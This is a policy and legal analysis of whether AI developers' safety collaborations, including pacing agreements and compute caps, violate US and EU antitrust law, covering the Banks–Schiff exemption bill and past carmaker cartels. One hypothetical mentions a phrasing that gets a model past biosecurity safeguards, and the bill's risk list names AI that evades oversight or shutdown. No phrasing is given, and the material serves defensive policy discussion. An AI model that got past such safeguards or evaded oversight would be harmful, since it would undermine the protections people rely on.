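European competition law applies to American developers when their agreements affect customers in Europe. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between member states. It specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development, or investment", and a cap on training compute comes close to that wording. It also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching a full agreement. Public announcements normally don't count as concerted practices, but regulators may suspect one if rivals seem to be negotiating through a series of announcements.

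Europe's nearest equivalent to the per se rule covers agreements that restrict competition "by object", which means that a regulator doesn't need to prove their actual effects. In the *Beef Industry Development Society* case (2008), Irish beef processors planned to cut their industry's capacity by about 25% because it had far more than it needed. The Court of Justice held that this was a restriction by object even though the processors also had a legitimate aim. Firms can still try to justify such an agreement under Article 101(3).

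To succeed, they have to prove four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The agreement doesn't let the firms eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

A six-month compute cap might satisfy the first condition if the firms could show that it would produce better safeguards. European law is more flexible than American law on the second condition. It can count benefits to people outside the market if those people are largely the same as the customers inside it. An attack that shut down banks would hurt most AI subscribers along with everyone else, so avoiding it could count as a benefit to them.

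The third condition is probably the hardest. The firms would have to explain why they couldn't get the same benefit from more testing, stronger containment or separate decisions to slow down. They would also have to justify the cap's length, since a six-month cap isn't indispensable if three months would do. On the fourth condition, A, B and C could say that they still compete on price and customer service. A regulator might reply that customers mainly choose a frontier model for what it can do.

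The 2021 car emissions case is a warning for developers that want to agree on safety targets. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, although the companies hadn't fixed any prices. AI developers could make the same mistake by agreeing that nobody will exceed a common safety level. A minimum standard carries much less legal risk, provided each firm stays free to do better.

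The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it assesses cooperation between competitors, are fairly lenient on standards. A standard normally raises no problem under Article 101(1) if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can access it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A closed consortium fails the participation condition, which doesn't make its standard illegal but does mean the Commission would examine the actual effects. The guidelines accept that a small group is sometimes necessary to get a standard adopted, and that keeping outsiders informed and consulting them can reduce the harm to competition.

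Europe has a separate antitrust exemption for joint research, but competitors usually qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. A, B and C have 80%, so they would have to assess their joint laboratory on its own facts. It would probably pass, since it leaves each firm free to pursue its own research and choose its own release dates.

The table compares the three versions, assuming that the members have 80% of the market.

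| Agreement | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | US research statute | Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety research, separate timetables | Rule of reason; very probably lawful | Covered; damages limited if the firms notify | Probably lawful, but too large for the automatic exemption |
| Common published test, applied separately | Rule of reason; probably lawful if outsiders can use the test and object to it | Research probably covered; a closed standards body probably not | Normally lawful if all four standard-setting conditions are met; otherwise depends on effects |
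| Six-month cap on training compute | Serious risk of per se illegality; likely to fail under the rule of reason too | Not covered | Probably a restriction by object; lawful only if the firms prove all four conditions of Article 101(3) |

The two systems differ most on the cap. An American court might never hear the evidence that the cap would prevent a disaster, while European regulators would have to consider that evidence but could still find it inadequate. Developers that sell the same models in both places need to satisfy both laws, so a cap that breaks the Sherman Act would still be illegal in the United States even if it were justified under European law.

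## Whether such groups need an antitrust exemption

Much of the cooperation AI developers want is probably already legal. A court would very likely accept a joint safety laboratory and reject a six-month cap on training compute. An antitrust exemption, a statute that removes specified conduct from antitrust liability, would therefore matter most for agreements like the cap. But supporters of an exemption argue that developers also avoid harmless cooperation because they can't tell whether it is legal. The antitrust agencies could give them some reassurance without waiting for Congress.

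### From existing law to a new statute

The table runs from the least protection to the most.

| Choice | Whom it binds | How long it takes | Can private plaintiffs still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act under existing law | Nobody, beyond the law itself | As long as the firm's own lawyers need | Yes |
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | No court; the agency can change its position later | Often months | Yes |
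| General agency guidance | No court, though judges may find it persuasive | Months or years to write, then available at once | Yes |
| Talks under government mediation | Nobody, unless a statute gives the talks legal effect | Days for a meeting, much longer for a formal agreement | Yes, unless a statute provides a defence |
| Statutory exemption | Agencies, courts and private plaintiffs | Usually years | Only over conduct outside the exemption, though they can dispute what falls outside |

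A firm that relies on existing law asks its own lawyers and goes ahead with the joint work. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that, in practice, company lawyers can't confidently give researchers general permission to call their counterparts at a rival. Busy researchers may give up on calling if each call needs a legal review, and small firms with few lawyers have the most trouble.

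A firm can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists three possible answers: the department doesn't currently intend to sue, it declines to state its intentions, or it will sue. The department can change its mind even after a favourable answer. The FTC's advisory opinions are similar. The Commission can withdraw one, but it normally won't act against a firm for what the firm did in good faith while the opinion stood. Neither kind of document prevents customers, rivals or state attorneys general from suing.

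Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is far too slow for a warning about a live attack. But in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about COVID-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the information they needed, and they could make the same promise to AI developers now.

Felstead found no legal barrier to a request from a frontier developer, but knew of no such developer that had made one. He suggests that developers fear the second answer, which would leave them just as uncertain and might prompt an investigation. That fear is sensible, but they complained of uncertainty without using the main procedure for reducing it. Stanley Woodward's offer of a meeting at the department may help. A meeting would not commit the department to anything, but a developer with a specific plan could learn whether a formal request would be worthwhile.

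General guidance reaches every firm at once, including those that would never ask an agency for a letter. But an agency can't use it to create an exemption. Mondaq draws this lesson from a January 2025 FTC statement on workers who organise, in which the Commission could only interpret an exemption Congress had already passed.

Officials could also sit in on rivals' discussions. Their presence can keep the conversation away from prices, but it gives the participants no immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and argued that federal officials knew about and approved the programme. The Supreme Court held that official approval didn't protect them, because Congress hadn't authorised it.

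Congress has authorised something similar in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which Felstead recommends for further study. The section lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow the rules a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A president could plausibly use it against AI-assisted attacks on power grids, since the Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence, but using it for a general slowdown of AI development would be hard to justify.

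### The guidelines the agencies withdrew

For 24 years, firms planning to work with a competitor could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The agencies promised to apply the rule of reason to any restriction that was reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project, even if it resembled something they would usually condemn outright. They also described "safety zones" for collaborations they would presume lawful, including those between firms with a combined market share of 20% or less and joint research that at least three other independent research efforts could replace.

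The safety zones would have given the leading AI developers little protection, as Felstead admits. The three imaginary firms in the previous section had 80% of the market, four times the general limit. Their joint laboratory might have qualified under the research zone, but only if three of the five small developers could do comparable safety research.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that the law and technology had moved on. The FTC's vote was three to two. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Commission, voted against the withdrawal and objected to leaving businesses with no replacement. He has also criticized an AI exemption, which is compatible with his view that firms need guidance.

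The agencies have since asked for public comments on new guidelines. Just Security lists several organisations that used their comments to ask for advice on AI security, including the research institute RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which usually favours less regulation. Several antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in July 2026 wanted safety zones back, and one said clear numbers make it easier to advise clients. By September the Justice Department was considering guidance specifically on AI safety, according to a Bloomberg report that Mondaq cites. Neither general guidelines nor AI guidance seems to have appeared by mid-November, when experts were still recommending both.

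### What the two sides disagree about

Dario Amodei wants a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. His supporters call such a waiver narrow because it would cover only safety. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The same request can be called narrow because it covers only one subject, and broad because it would allow limits on output, which are among the main things antitrust law exists to prevent.

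OpenAI doesn't think it needs an antitrust waiver for what it is doing now. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reports that these talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not a broad agreement to slow development. So OpenAI can be right about its own talks even if Amodei is right that a pacing agreement needs antitrust protection.

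The best evidence that antitrust law is holding back useful work is testimony from Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security quotes him as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and reports that they hadn't discussed how to counter it at all. This is consistent with Bloomberg's April report that three members were sharing information to detect distillation, since they appear to have gone no further than detection. Just Security also reports that, in off-the-record meetings, employees of leading developers often blame antitrust advice for the lack of cooperation.

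Meserole works for the companies that would benefit from an exemption, and the people who wrote the article helped develop an earlier proposal for one and advised the sponsors of the current bill. They concede that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the firms from cooperating. An exemption can remove only the legal reason for silence, so a developer that hides an embarrassing failure because it fears losing customers will go on hiding it.

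Former enforcers from the Biden administration doubt that the legal reason is a strong one. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, argues that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work." Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, points out that the law already covers dangerous and defective products. By her argument, a developer that can be sued for releasing an unsafe model has a reason to wait whether or not its rivals do. However, liability is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe, because the damages might far exceed what any company could pay.

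Ferguson's "moat-digging" objection is that if leading developers helped write the industry's rules and could also coordinate with each other, they could make entry expensive and then compete less among themselves. This is a strong argument against exempting a group that also sets binding standards, but a much weaker one against a law that only lets firms share attack data, which would not raise a newcomer's costs.

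Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They want structured safety talks as a stopgap until Washington provides real leadership. An accusation about motive needs its own evidence, and Congress could reasonably reject a bad exemption even if the people asking for it were sincere.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts about AI in November 2026. Most opposed a statute but saw value in agency guidance, and virtually none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because an agency can easily amend it when technology changes, whereas Congress might leave an obsolete statute in force. The Chamber doesn't name the respondents, so readers can't check whom they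 work for, but a business lobby is unlikely to pick a panel hostile to business cooperation.

Felstead supports both a statute and guidance. He doubts that most safety collaboration is illegal, and would protect it mainly because fear of a lawsuit can deter firms from lawful work. He thinks legislation is the cleanest solution and that gridlock in Congress is the main obstacle to it.

Agency guidance could relieve most of the fear about technical warnings, because a court would probably approve of them anyway. It can't do that for a pacing agreement. One of the Chamber's experts argues that the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers* may stop even the agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition. And if the agencies promised not to sue, the firms' customers still could. Developers that want to slow down together therefore need an exemption from Congress, though Congress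 could also order the slowdown itself.

### What the Banks–Schiff bill covers

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an antitrust exemption on 23 July 2026, with a companion bill in the House from Republican Bob Latta and Democrat George Whitesides. Supporters of the exemption include Google, a software trade association and the advocacy group Encode AI. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), Encode AI's Sunny Gandhi said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if they could coordinate without legal risk.

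The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes its operators to lose control of it, with a significant effect on security, health or safety.
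- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, contain it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or serves one of the four countries.

The bill protects any "2 or more non-Federal entities". It takes the term "non-Federal entity" from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, where it includes private companies and state and local governments but not foreign powers. A startup or a hospital could use the exemption as easily as Google could. But a group using it wouldn't have to admit anyone else, so a closed consortium could qualify without changing its membership rules.

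Two kinds of conduct would get protection. Firms could share information or assistance about a covered risk, including software and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. For such an agreement, they would first have to give the head of the Antitrust Division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for a reply.

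In both cases the firms must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, which the bill defines to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct may serve other purposes. A firm that receives information must also have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a firm being sued must raise it and prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. Private parties can therefore still challenge a firm in court, and the firm may go through months of costly evidence-gathering before it learns whether the exemption applies. If the defence succeeds, the firm owes nothing. The definition of antitrust laws also includes state laws that are consistent with the federal ones, so the exemption would largely close the gap that guidance leaves open, though it would not affect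 cases in Europe.

The bill would let rivals agree to hold back their products, but a legislator who read only the sponsors' summary could easily miss this. The summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, focuses on Chinese distillation, including a case in which Anthropic found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Under what companies "can do", it lists only sharing information and assistance. It mentions coordinated action only in passing, as something that needs advance notice.

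The summary also lists boycotts, price fixing and market allocation among the things that stay illegal. But the bill's clause on those offences applies only to sharing information, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. The bill also doesn't require such agreements to concern the parties' own models. If three cloud companies agreed not to rent chips to an outside developer whose next model they considered dangerous, they could argue that they were "limiting" the "training" of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would still have to prove an exclusive security purpose, and a court might well reject their reading. But an excluded rival shouldn't have to depend on that, and Congress could fix the problem by extending the clause to agreements to delay or limit AI.

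An earlier version of the July bill gave enforcers more power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta offered to the defence bill in June, required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could seek an injunction if it found that firms were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", even if they had a genuine safety purpose. The July bill leaves out the FTC, and if firms prove a safety purpose, the Attorney General can stop them only by showing that their actions are likely to increase the covered risks overall. The July bill is tighter in a few other places, such as the definition of a threat to infrastructure, which no longer includes "national economic security".

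### Its fate in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so legislators often use it to pass measures that might not pass alone. Bloomberg reported in mid-September, citing one person, that the proposal was in the bill. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before negotiations, which leaves open whether the exemption survived them.

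*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by 15 October. Lawmakers were still arguing about the final text at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add limits on chip exports to China after a scandal at Nvidia, which gives negotiators a more prominent AI issue to settle.

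The exemption will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it is in the final bill or passes separately. Its sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. They would have some help, since Whitesides is one of three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety.

### How the 2015 Act is different

The sponsors modelled their bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange signs of a cyberattack, defensive measures and related help without breaking antitrust law. Congress passed it 20 months after the agencies issued their 2014 statement on the same subject. According to Just Security, the Act may have done little to change what was legal, but it made firms far more certain about it.

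The Act doesn't protect agreements to delay a product. Like the Banks–Schiff bill, it keeps price fixing, boycotts and some other conduct illegal, but it also forbids exchanges of customer lists and of "information regarding future competitive planning", which the bill does not. The bill's sponsors may have had a good reason to leave these exchanges out, because a developer can hardly warn rivals about an unreleased model without revealing something about its plans, and a list of accounts suspected of distillation is a list of customers. But these are also the exchanges most likely to help rivals coordinate or to hurt an innocent customer. A better bill would ban them, with an exception for details that the recipient needs to respond to the danger.

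The 2015 Act also had an expiry date, which forced Congress to review it. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress then revived it for short periods. A draft federal AI law released in June 2026 would extend it through the 2035 financial year, but Roll Call reported that political objections had helped delay a long-term renewal. Its status in December 2026 is uncertain, so a company should check before relying on it. The Banks–Schiff bill has no expiry date. It takes several definitions from the 2015 Act, and its sponsors could write them out in full to avoid an argument about a lapsed statute.

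### Two requests under the bill

Suppose developer A finds that its unreleased model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a dangerous virus, and that a certain phrasing of the question gets past the safeguards. Developer A sends the phrasing and a description of the failure to developers B and C, which test their own models and block the phrasing.

The bill would clearly cover this warning, because the danger is on its list, the information helps to prevent that danger, and A doesn't have to notify the government first. Existing law would probably allow the warning too, for the reasons the agencies gave in 2014. The exemption would therefore only save A time, by letting its lawyers approve a whole category of warnings in advance.

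B would lose its protection if its security team passed the warning to its release planners and they used it to time a launch. A would keep its protection, because the limit on misuse applies to the recipient. If A also mentioned that it planned to release the model in March, it would need to show that B and C had a safety reason to know the date. The bill wouldn't require A to tell anyone besides B and C, but it would also protect a warning to companies that make synthetic DNA.

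Suppose A, B and C agree that for six months none of them will release a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. They notify the Justice Department, naming offensive cyber weapons as the risk, and the agreement takes effect the same day.

This agreement would be in serious legal danger without the bill, and under the bill the outcome would depend almost entirely on the agreement's purpose. The delay will save each firm money and protect sales of its current models. The firms could still be protected, because they can benefit from the delay without that being its purpose. But an email from a finance director who pushed for a six-month delay to save computing costs could ruin their defence.

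The risk would still be large enough to matter. Suppose the firms face the same $900 million in triple damages as in the previous section's example. If the agreement is otherwise illegal and the firms' lawyers think the firms have an 80% chance of proving their purpose, the expected damages are 20% of $900 million, or $180 million. The firms might accept that risk if they had found an alarming capability, but they would be less likely to accept it just to take a precaution.

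If the firms prove their purpose, nobody can object that a six-month delay was too long. The bill has no test for whether three months would have been enough, or whether customers lost more than the public gained. The firms could renew the delay repeatedly by sending new notices. Customers might not know about it, because the department must keep the notices confidential and may use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction.

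The six-month compute cap from the previous section could also qualify. The bill lists "training" among the activities that firms may limit and self-improving AI among the covered risks. It requires a specific risk, so firms would probably fail if their notice only called rapid progress dangerous. They might succeed if they explained how larger training runs could lead to self-improvement and then to loss of control. The bill would therefore protect much of what Amodei has asked for.

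There is a respectable argument for an exemption. Just Security points out that if several American firms have similar models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them for distillation. A firm that restricts its own release achieves little unless the others do the same. A firm might also want to give the government 90 days to test a model, instead of the 30 in a recent executive order, but fear losing ground if it did so alone. In both cases the firms need an agreement, and a ban on all coordinated delay would prevent it. But neither example requires an indefinite agreement that customers don't know about.

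### What makes an exemption narrow

The bill covers a narrow range of dangers but lets firms respond to them in many ways. The table shows the choices that matter most.

| Drafting choice | Narrow version | Broad version | Banks–Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Warnings and technical help | Limits on development and release | Both |
| Dangers | A list of severe harms | "Safety" in general | A list of six |
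| Whose AI firms may restrict | Their own | Anyone's | Not specified |
| Government's role | Approval before the agreement starts | Notice, or nothing | Notice for delays, nothing for sharing |
| Harm to competition | Firms must choose the least harmful workable method | No test | No test |
| Publicity | Public notice, with dangerous details removed | Secret notice | Secret notice |
| Duration | Expiry dates for the law and each agreement | None | None |
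| Private lawsuits | Actual damages instead of triple | No damages | No damages if the firms prove the defence |

Congress should probably treat sharing information separately from agreeing to delay a product. A warning about a weapon may need to go out within an hour, so waiting for approval could make it useless, and a mistaken warning does limited harm. An agreement to delay a product does more harm and usually takes longer to arrange, so the firms can wait a few days for approval.

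Felstead's proposal for delays is a good starting point. It would amend the joint research statute to let firms agree to pauses in response to a specific danger through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process." Congress could implement this by letting firms delay a named class of their own models for 90 days after the Attorney General approves, with a new decision required for each extension. The Justice Department could publish the length of the delay and the general danger while withholding anything that would help an attacker. In an emergency, the delay could start immediately and end after ten days unless the department approved it.

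Such a law would give developers less certainty than they want, and a cautious or politically hostile Attorney General could block a badly needed delay. Congress could reduce the risk of a wrongful block by letting the firms appeal in court. It could also reduce the damages for an honest mistake from triple to actual losses, as it already does for joint research. In the six-month example, that would cut the firms' potential damages from $900 million to $300 million and still leave subscribers with a reason to sue.

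## Telling a safety purpose from a commercial one

Under the Banks–Schiff bill, whether a pacing agreement is legal would depend largely on why the firms made it. Their willingness to make it is poor evidence of their motive, because rivals that care only about money can have as much reason to slow down together as rivals that fear their own models.

### Why willingness to cooperate proves little

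In a hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, must each choose between racing and slowing down. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 5 each | A earns 0, B earns 7 |
| A races | A earns 7, B earns 0 | 2 each |

If B slows down, A earns 7 by racing and only 5 by slowing down. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and nothing by slowing down. A therefore earns more by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and earn 2. An enforceable pact to slow down would raise each firm's profit to 5, so both would want one.

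None of this depends on whether the developers' models are dangerous. Suppose racing gives the public better products worth $10 billion but carries a probability p of a disaster costing $5,000 billion, and slowing down removes both the benefit and the risk. The expected value of racing to the public is then 10 − 5,000p billion dollars.

| Chance of disaster if both race | Value of the race to the public | Effect of a pact on the public | Effect of a pact on each firm |
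|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −10 | +3 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| 1% | −40 | +40 | +3 |

If there is no danger, the pact is an ordinary cartel that costs the public $10 billion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, it saves the public an expected $50 billion for the same cost. The public breaks even at 0.2%. The firms would sign in all three cases, so someone who saw only their signatures couldn't tell which case it was.

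The result depends on the assumption that slowing down together is more profitable than racing. If the firms expected to earn only 1 each by slowing down, they would lose money by signing, and their signatures would be evidence that they feared a disaster. An investigator should therefore look for profit forecasts that the members made before anyone questioned their motives.

The model leaves out other developers, which might keep racing, so that both the customers and the risk move to them. It also treats the public's benefit as lost when it may only be delayed, and it ignores the harm a disaster would do to the firms. If a disaster cost each firm $300 billion, a 1% chance of one would raise each firm's gain from the pact from $3 billion to $6 billion. Even a selfish firm would then care about the danger, but it would still want the pact if there were no danger. Developers also usually know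 more than anyone else about p, the chance of disaster, and a firm that profits from slowing down has a reason to overstate it.

### What each purpose predicts

Members have a safety purpose, as the term is used here, if they would drop even a profitable restriction once the danger had passed. They have a commercial purpose if they would keep a profitable restriction even without any danger. Nobody can observe either purpose directly, but the two lead to different conduct.

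| Question | If the purpose is safety | If the purpose is commercial | Why the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules bind members' own profitable products? | Yes, including the models that earn the most now | Mainly products that outsiders sell, or members' distant plans | The most dangerous models may be future ones |
| Can cheaper rivals comply? | Yes, if their models are as safe | Only with difficulty, because of high fixed costs or bans on whole types of product | Some cheap models may really be harder to control |
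| Do restrictions end when the danger does? | Yes, on a set date or after a test | No, or only when it suits the members | Nobody may know when the danger has ended |
| Do members accept rules they did not write? | Yes, even costly ones | Only rules that they already meet | Outsiders can write bad rules, and members may honestly object |
| Does lobbying match the stated aims? | Yes, including in private drafts and amendments | Members praise safety in public and weaken the law in private | Firms change their minds |

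The question about members' own products is usually the most informative, because restricting those products can cost members money. A member that withdraws a popular model after it fails the group's test loses measurable sales, whereas it loses nothing by voting to make another developer's model harder to sell.

### How much a piece of evidence should count

An observer who thinks a safety purpose and a commercial purpose are equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1. For each new fact, the observer should estimate how likely it would be under each purpose and multiply the odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods.

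Almost any group would launch with a statement about protecting the public, so the statement is about equally likely under a safety purpose or a commercial one. An observer who began by giving a safety purpose a 50% chance would therefore stay near 50%. If a member then does something four times as likely under a safety purpose as under a commercial one, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. An observer who began at 20% would reach only 50%.

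A firm's failure to act is usually weaker evidence of its purpose than an action would be. Suppose 20% of firms with a safety purpose would pause alone, but only 5% of firms with a commercial one would. A pause is then four times as likely from a firm with a safety purpose. But 80% of the safety firms and 95% of the commercial ones would carry on, so seeing a firm carry on lowers the probability that it has a safety purpose only from 50% to about 46%. In the two-firm example, even a badly frightened developer might keep racing, because pausing alone would cost it all its profit and leave the danger from its rival in place.

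If two acts were independent and each was four times as likely under a safety purpose as under a commercial one, together they would raise even odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If a company delays a model, announces the delay and then publishes an essay about it, the observer should count these as one piece of evidence, not three. Critics make the same mistake if they count a rival's complaint and five articles that quote it as six pieces of evidence.

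Most companies also have more than one motive. Even colleagues who support the same pause can have different reasons. Strong evidence that safety was one reason for an agreement doesn't establish that it was the only reason, but the Banks–Schiff bill would require firms to prove something close to that second claim.

### The carmakers and smog

Official documents on two car pollution cases show a good deal about what competitors did under a respectable joint programme. In the earlier case, American carmakers worked together on smog.

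In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, found that gasoline vapours mixed with other gases formed smog under ultraviolet light. The carmakers had denied that cars contributed to air pollution. Once scientists generally accepted his theory, the companies gave the problem to the Automobile Manufacturers Association, a trade group whose members made 99% of American cars, trucks and buses. They said their purpose was to solve the problem together as quickly as possible. Time's *Autos*, a news report from the period, notes that the federal government had encouraged them to cooperate.

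In 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The department accused them of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls and of not competing to buy outsiders' patents, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). An inventor with a good device would normally hope that one carmaker would buy it to get ahead of the others. If the carmakers all act together, the inventor effectively has only one possible buyer.

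Much of the public evidence comes from a document that Representative Phillip Burton of California published in the Congressional Record (1971). He got it from people he called reliable, who described it as a confidential Justice Department memorandum recommending criminal charges. It quotes a letter in which the head of General Motors' fuels department wrote that exhaust controls "cannot be justified on a business basis" and that only a law requiring them offered any hope of a return. In January 1960, a visitor from the chemical company Du Pont reported that carmakers wanted to avoid installing a device that added cost without improving performance or style. An internal association paper from 1965 said the industry was not prepared to start "any voluntary program" of fitting exhaust controls nationwide.

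A carmaker acting alone can lawfully decide that a device won't be profitable, so this reluctance doesn't prove a conspiracy. The evidence about the joint programme is more damaging. An association document described a committee that would direct all the industry's efforts "on a non-competitive basis". A former head of American Motors' emissions department testified that the policy covered installing and marketing the devices as well as research. Under such a policy, a company that perfected a device early couldn't use it to gain an advantage over its competitors. But the memorandum gives only the prosecutors' side, and no trial tested its claims.

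Independent manufacturers also provided a check on the carmakers' claims. The carmakers had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by outside companies, the carmakers announced that they could fit their own to the 1966 models. A closed consortium may lose this kind of check if it keeps outsiders away from the technical work.

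The grand jury sat for 18 months without indicting anyone. The government then settled its civil case in October 1969, after eight months of negotiation. Several states and cities wanted the companies to admit liability, which would have helped them claim triple damages, but the companies refused. The Justice Department kept the grand jury evidence under seal, though claimants with a good reason could ask a court for it.

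A later version of the settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), banned agreements to delay installation but allowed lawful joint research. It also required the companies to license certain older patents free of charge and to send the government copies of some new agreements. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement had also forbidden the companies to conspire to present a united front to regulators. The case is good evidence of how a joint programme could conceal a delay, but it is weaker evidence that this programme did so, because the companies admitted nothing and no court made findings.

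### The carmakers and diesel exhaust

The European case is firmer because the Commission made a formal decision. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which carmakers can remove by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen held regular technical meetings to develop this system. Their stated purpose was to meet the minimum standards European law introduced in 2007.

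According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), an official letter about the decision, the companies coordinated their AdBlue tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. They did both from June 2009 to October 2014.

The size of the tank and the distance it must last affect how well a car can clean its exhaust. For example, if a 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 kilometres, the car can use an average of one litre per 1,000 kilometres. A company that wants to clean more thoroughly needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Once the companies had settled both figures, each had less reason to fear that a competitor would sell a cleaner car.

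Daimler's report to the Commission exposed the cartel. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) puts Volkswagen's fine at close to €500 million and BMW's at close to €375 million. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) says this was the first time the Commission had fined companies solely for colluding to restrict a technical development. Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of EU competition policy, described the case as "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", according to Sharing4Good's *Antitrust*.

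PBS's *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion* quotes Volkswagen as saying that the talks were never implemented, that customers were never harmed, and that all the carmakers' tanks were "two to three times" bigger than the sizes discussed. BMW said the talks had no influence on its products. If so, buyers may have lost little, but what the companies tried to agree on is still evidence of their purpose. Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) says the Commission found no sign that the companies had coordinated the use of illegal devices to cheat emission tests.

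The Commission's letter also lists eight kinds of cooperation that its competition staff saw no reason to pursue. For instance:

- The carmakers could standardise the opening for refilling AdBlue, because drivers could then use any bottle or pump and the exhaust system would work just as well.
- They could set joint quality requirements for parts, because these were minimums and each company could demand more.
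- They could share data on future demand for AdBlue, provided that it was anonymous and aggregated.
- They could agree on a common position about new emission laws, provided that they didn't use it to coordinate their conduct in the market.

A common format for AI incident reports is like the standard refilling opening, while an agreed maximum amount of safety testing would be more like the tank size. A pacing agreement doesn't fit either comparison well, since it limits the product and leaves each member free to add safeguards. These cases are therefore more relevant as a warning to groups that set safety standards than to groups that slow development.

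### What the developers' pauses reveal

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training are probably the best recent evidence that the developers have a safety purpose. Each company acted alone, while its competitors were free to carry on. A firm that cared only about profit, like those in the two-firm example, wouldn't normally do that.

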